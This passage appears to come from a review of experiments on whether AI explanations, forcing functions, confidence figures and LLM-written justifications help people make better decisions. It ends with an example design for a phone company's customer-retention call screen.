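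Useful feedback is hard to get in all three fields. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. A retention agent sees that a customer stayed but not whether the call was the reason. A doctor who treats a patient because of a warning can't tell whether the complication would have happened without the treatment. Fraud analysts, however, do get regular feedback.

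### Ratings and stand-in tasks

Experiments disagree partly because researchers measure success in different ways. Many ask people how much they like or trust an explanation. Others use a substitute task, such as asking people to predict the model's output. Alufaisan and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2020), who showed that preference and trust do not predict how well people decide, and that success at predicting the AI's output may not either.

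Testing whether people can predict a model's output is a poor substitute for testing whether they make good decisions. Suppose a fraud model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation lets an analyst predict its output every time. The analyst gets a perfect score on the prediction task, but if they learn nothing else and make the same decisions as the model, only 80 of those decisions will be right. The perfect score includes credit for predicting the model's 20 mistakes, which human review is supposed to catch.

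Haag read 444 articles in full, and only 27 qualified. The exclusions included 101 articles that did not measure people's performance on a task, 82 that had no suitable comparison group, and 15 that asked people to predict the model's output. A designer who searches the wider literature will find many favourable results for explanations, but most of them do not show whether explanations led to better decisions than the prediction alone.

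## Which ways of presenting an explanation improve decisions?

No way of presenting an explanation has improved decisions reliably across tasks. People follow fewer wrong predictions if they have to think before they see the advice, or if they see evidence for every option instead of one recommendation. But they also tend to reject more correct predictions. Staff often like written explanations best, but readers can find them about as convincing when the prediction is wrong as when it is right.

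### Text or charts?

Car manufacturers sometimes pay part of a customer's repair bill as a gesture of goodwill, without any legal duty to do so. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, studied a manufacturer where a model recommends how much to pay and an assessor decides. They showed 23 assessors, developers and business specialists the same kind of SHAP explanation in four forms:

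- a list of the most influential facts, grouped by whether they raised or lowered the payment;
- a text that set the facts supporting the request against those that favoured paying less;
- a chart with arrows that push the payment up or down from the average;
- a chart with a line that moves from the average to the recommendation, one described fact at a time.

About half of the participants preferred the second form of explanation, including roughly two-thirds of the assessors. They agreed that the explanations increased their trust, would speed up their work and would make them follow the recommendation. But the study collected only opinions, so it can't show whether the explanations would have led anyone to pay a more suitable amount. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust may lead to overreliance. BMW funded the study and employed two of its authors.

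The preference for text is still useful to know because an assessor or a retention agent who has to give a customer reasons can read out a sentence more easily than a chart. A technical test in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* also suggests that the text should be short. Small changes to a car's mileage, age or repair costs altered the two leading reasons in at most 4% of cases, but the top five in about half.

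In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 online participants predicted whether university students would drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw feature attributions as coloured highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text. When the AI disagreed with participants, their odds of switching to its answer were 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with the text. Highlights did not significantly change these odds.

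The text did little to help people without AI experience judge when to switch to the AI's answer. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. For people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The comparison with people who saw no explanation is imperfect, because the text and bar chart groups took part in a later round with a different AI.

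Many participants hardly read the explanations. In one of them, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. In that case the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. Across all cases, people spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A designer therefore can't assume that staff will notice a strange reason for a prediction they already believe.

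### Asking for a judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases.

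Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table combines these last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another:

| Result | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
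| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the cases the AI got right. A forcing design is therefore most useful where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

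The forcing designs hurt user ratings less than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task harder. They also gave the designs slightly lower scores for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance.

Every AI condition included an explanation, so the experiment shows the effect of the delay or first judgement, not of the explanation. Asking specialists to judge first may also lead them to underuse good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged first used an AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

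### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Under his approach, called evaluative AI, the software would show evidence for and against each option the person is considering, instead of recommending one answer and giving reasons for it. Miller accepts that recommendations may still work best for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI as more mentally demanding and better suited to experts who have time to weigh important decisions.

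Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They measured how strongly a fact *x* supports an option *h* by its weight of evidence:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)].

If a poor location is three times as common among low-priced houses as among the others, it adds log 3 to the evidence for a low price. A fact that is less common among low-priced houses gets a negative weight and counts against a low price. The method treats facts as independent, so it can count the same evidence twice when two facts are related.

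One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not which price it was about. A third group saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation.

| Participants saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence only | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for every price | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

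The Brier score penalises confident wrong answers, so lower is better. Showing evidence for every price gave the best score and took no longer than showing the recommendation.

However, half of the model's predictions in this test were wrong, which favours any design that makes people follow the model less. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every price lowered overreliance by about 21 points and raised underreliance by about seven. At those rates, even if everyone who avoided a wrong prediction had picked the right price, showing evidence for every price would produce more correct answers than the recommendation only if the model were right less than about 76% of the time.

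People can also rely too much on evidence. In a follow-up study, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, and everyone in the group shown that evidence chose it, but the house had sold for a high price.

In a second test, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people with no AI, people given a recommendation and people who explored evidence without a recommendation. Exploring evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

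The designs did change how much evidence people required before they said yes. Write *H* for the share of real themes a person accepts and *F* for the share of false ones. The threshold is

*c* = −½ × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher *c* means that the person says yes less readily. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation left it about where it was without AI.

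People without AI were very reluctant to say yes. The recommendations lowered their threshold for doing so, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, but this moved them closer to neutral. Whether such a shift does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A fraud analyst who needs less evidence to reject a payment will stop more frauds but also turn away more honest customers.

### Confidence, stakes and personality

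A confidence figure gives people an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be right, which an attribution does not provide. It helps only if it is well calibrated.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 242 people on loans and job applications. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct decision were 2.8 times as high if it displayed high confidence rather than low. Confidence had a stronger effect than the type of explanation. But every participant saw the confidence figure, and cases that are easy for a model are probably easier for people too, so the analysis can't show how much displaying the figure contributed.

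Direct comparisons give mixed results on whether showing a model's confidence alongside its prediction improves decisions. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to uncertain suggestions made no significant difference. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which information about a model's uncertainty improved decisions compared with the prediction alone. The primary care doctors in the skin disease experiment did best with a diagnosis and a confidence level, but no group saw the diagnosis alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the confidence level helped.

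*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) gives no support for relying on high stakes to make people check AI advice more carefully. In the study, 52 people diagnosed a bone disease in invented creatures, with AI advice but no explanations. One group could lose a larger bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer to decide than the other group but followed wrong advice more often, and were no more accurate. Both groups rated the diagnoses as about equally important, so the study may not have changed how serious the task felt.

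Personality might affect which design suits a person, but the findings conflict, and there is too little evidence to justify giving different employees different screens. When the AI was wrong and unsure, Cau and Spano found that local explanations reduced overreliance among people who dislike effortful thinking and increased it among those who enjoy it. That result comes from only 133 decisions (p = 0.041). In the meal experiment, the forcing designs made no significant difference for either group across all cases. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped both groups find the right ingredient, but only people who enjoy effortful thinking also did significantly better at choosing the replacement.

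### Explanations from language models

A language model can put an attribution into words after another method has computed it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), SHAP selects the three features that contributed most to a prediction, and GPT-4o turns them into a short text. The researchers told GPT-4o to supplement the SHAP reasons, not replace them. A developer can check such a text against the numbers, though the model may still add its own interpretation, as LinkedIn's did.

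A language model can also make the recommendation itself and then write reasons for it. There may then be no separate calculation to check the reasons against. The model writes them by continuing the existing text, which includes its recommendation, so it can produce a sensible argument for the answer whether or not those reasons influenced it. Suppose the parents' education leads it to predict that a pupil will fail, but it writes about the pupil's study time instead. A reader could not tell this from the explanation. To test the stated reason, someone would have to change the study time in the record and rerun the model, ideally several times.

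Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's incomes and pupils' results and justify each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The prediction was the same in all three styles for 111 of 116 cases. How persuasive a justification sounded therefore depended on the instruction and did not indicate whether the prediction was right.

They then tested 320 people, some of whom saw only the predictions. None of the three styles significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI more often when its predictions came with reasons, whether it was right or wrong, even though they learned the correct answer after every case.

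Putting computed attributions into words does not solve overreliance. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw no explanations. The others could consult SHAP values, counterfactuals and three other methods through a dashboard or a chat. One chat had fixed menus. A second also steered people towards the facts they had relied on themselves, in the spirit of Miller's proposal. A third used GPT-4 to answer free-form questions.

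| Explanations through | Final accuracy | Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 min |
| Menu chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 min |
| Menu chat using people's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 min |

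Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all the explanation groups gave up right answers much more often than the group without explanations, and the GPT-4 group did so most. That group was also the worst at naming the features that most influenced the AI's output, though it spent the longest on the task. He and colleagues suspect that being able to ask questions gave people a false sense of understanding. Everyone in this experiment had made a judgement first, so doing that alone offers little protection against a persuasive explanation.

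Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had language models turn SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into well-written text. The text did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks, and it made them worse at spotting unreliable forecasts for unusual inputs. The readers were also language models, so the result is a reason for caution about such text but does not show how people would respond to it.

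*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the best result for machine-written explanations, using reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. People answered 72.5% correctly with explanations from a language model, 55.5% with explanations from experts, 48.5% with only the AI's answer and 47.0% with its predicted probabilities. The AI by itself scored 60%. With the language model's explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions it got wrong. The gain is large, although the reported statistics imply fewer than 100 participants.

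The task probably explains much of the difference. When the page contains everything needed to answer a question, a reader can follow the argument and find any faulty step. Readers can seldom do this with the reasons given for a credit or churn score. Written reasons are therefore more promising for checking whether an application meets a written rule than for predicting what a customer will do.

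### A design for a retention call

Suppose a phone company has already used an experiment to choose which customers to call, and the agent must decide what to discuss with each one. The next customer has an open complaint and recently had a price rise.

The screen first shows the customer's contract, usage, recent bills and complaints, but not yet a churn score or a suggested topic. The agent reads these and picks the most likely concern from a short list, such as the complaint, the price, little use of the service or "unclear". In this example, the agent picks the price. The meal experiment supports this step, although a delay worked about as well. Unlike a delay, a first judgement leaves a record, so the company can later count how often agents replaced a good judgement with a bad one.

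The screen then shows the possible topics side by side, with the facts for and against each and the results of earlier calls in which the company chose the topic at random. For customers like this one, calls about an open complaint prevented 15 departures in 100, and calls about price prevented four. Each figure appears with the number of calls it is based on, so the agent can see how reliable it is. The house-price experiment supports showing every option. If agents have only a few seconds per customer, a single recommended topic may work better.

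The explanation of the churn score comes last. It opens automatically only when the agent's choice differs from the topic with the best results, as it does here, because people read explanations more carefully when they disagree with the advice. It consists of two sentences from a fixed template: "This customer's risk is higher than that of customers who renewed, mainly because of a complaint that has been open for 12 days. The price rise in March also raised it." Each sentence links to the complaint or the bill. The explanation is written as text because the car manufacturer's staff preferred it, and it gives two reasons because the top two were the most stable in the manufacturer's technical test. The fixed template prevents a language model from adding persuasive text, and the loan experiment is a reason not to add a chat.

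The agent then chooses a topic, makes the call and can change course if the customer raises something else. Except for the staff survey, the evidence for these steps comes from members of the public working on other tasks. Raees and Papangelis found the same limitation in 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed. The company should therefore test the design on its own agents. It could leave out the two sentences for a random half of the calls where they would normally appear, then compare how many customers stay and how long the agents take.
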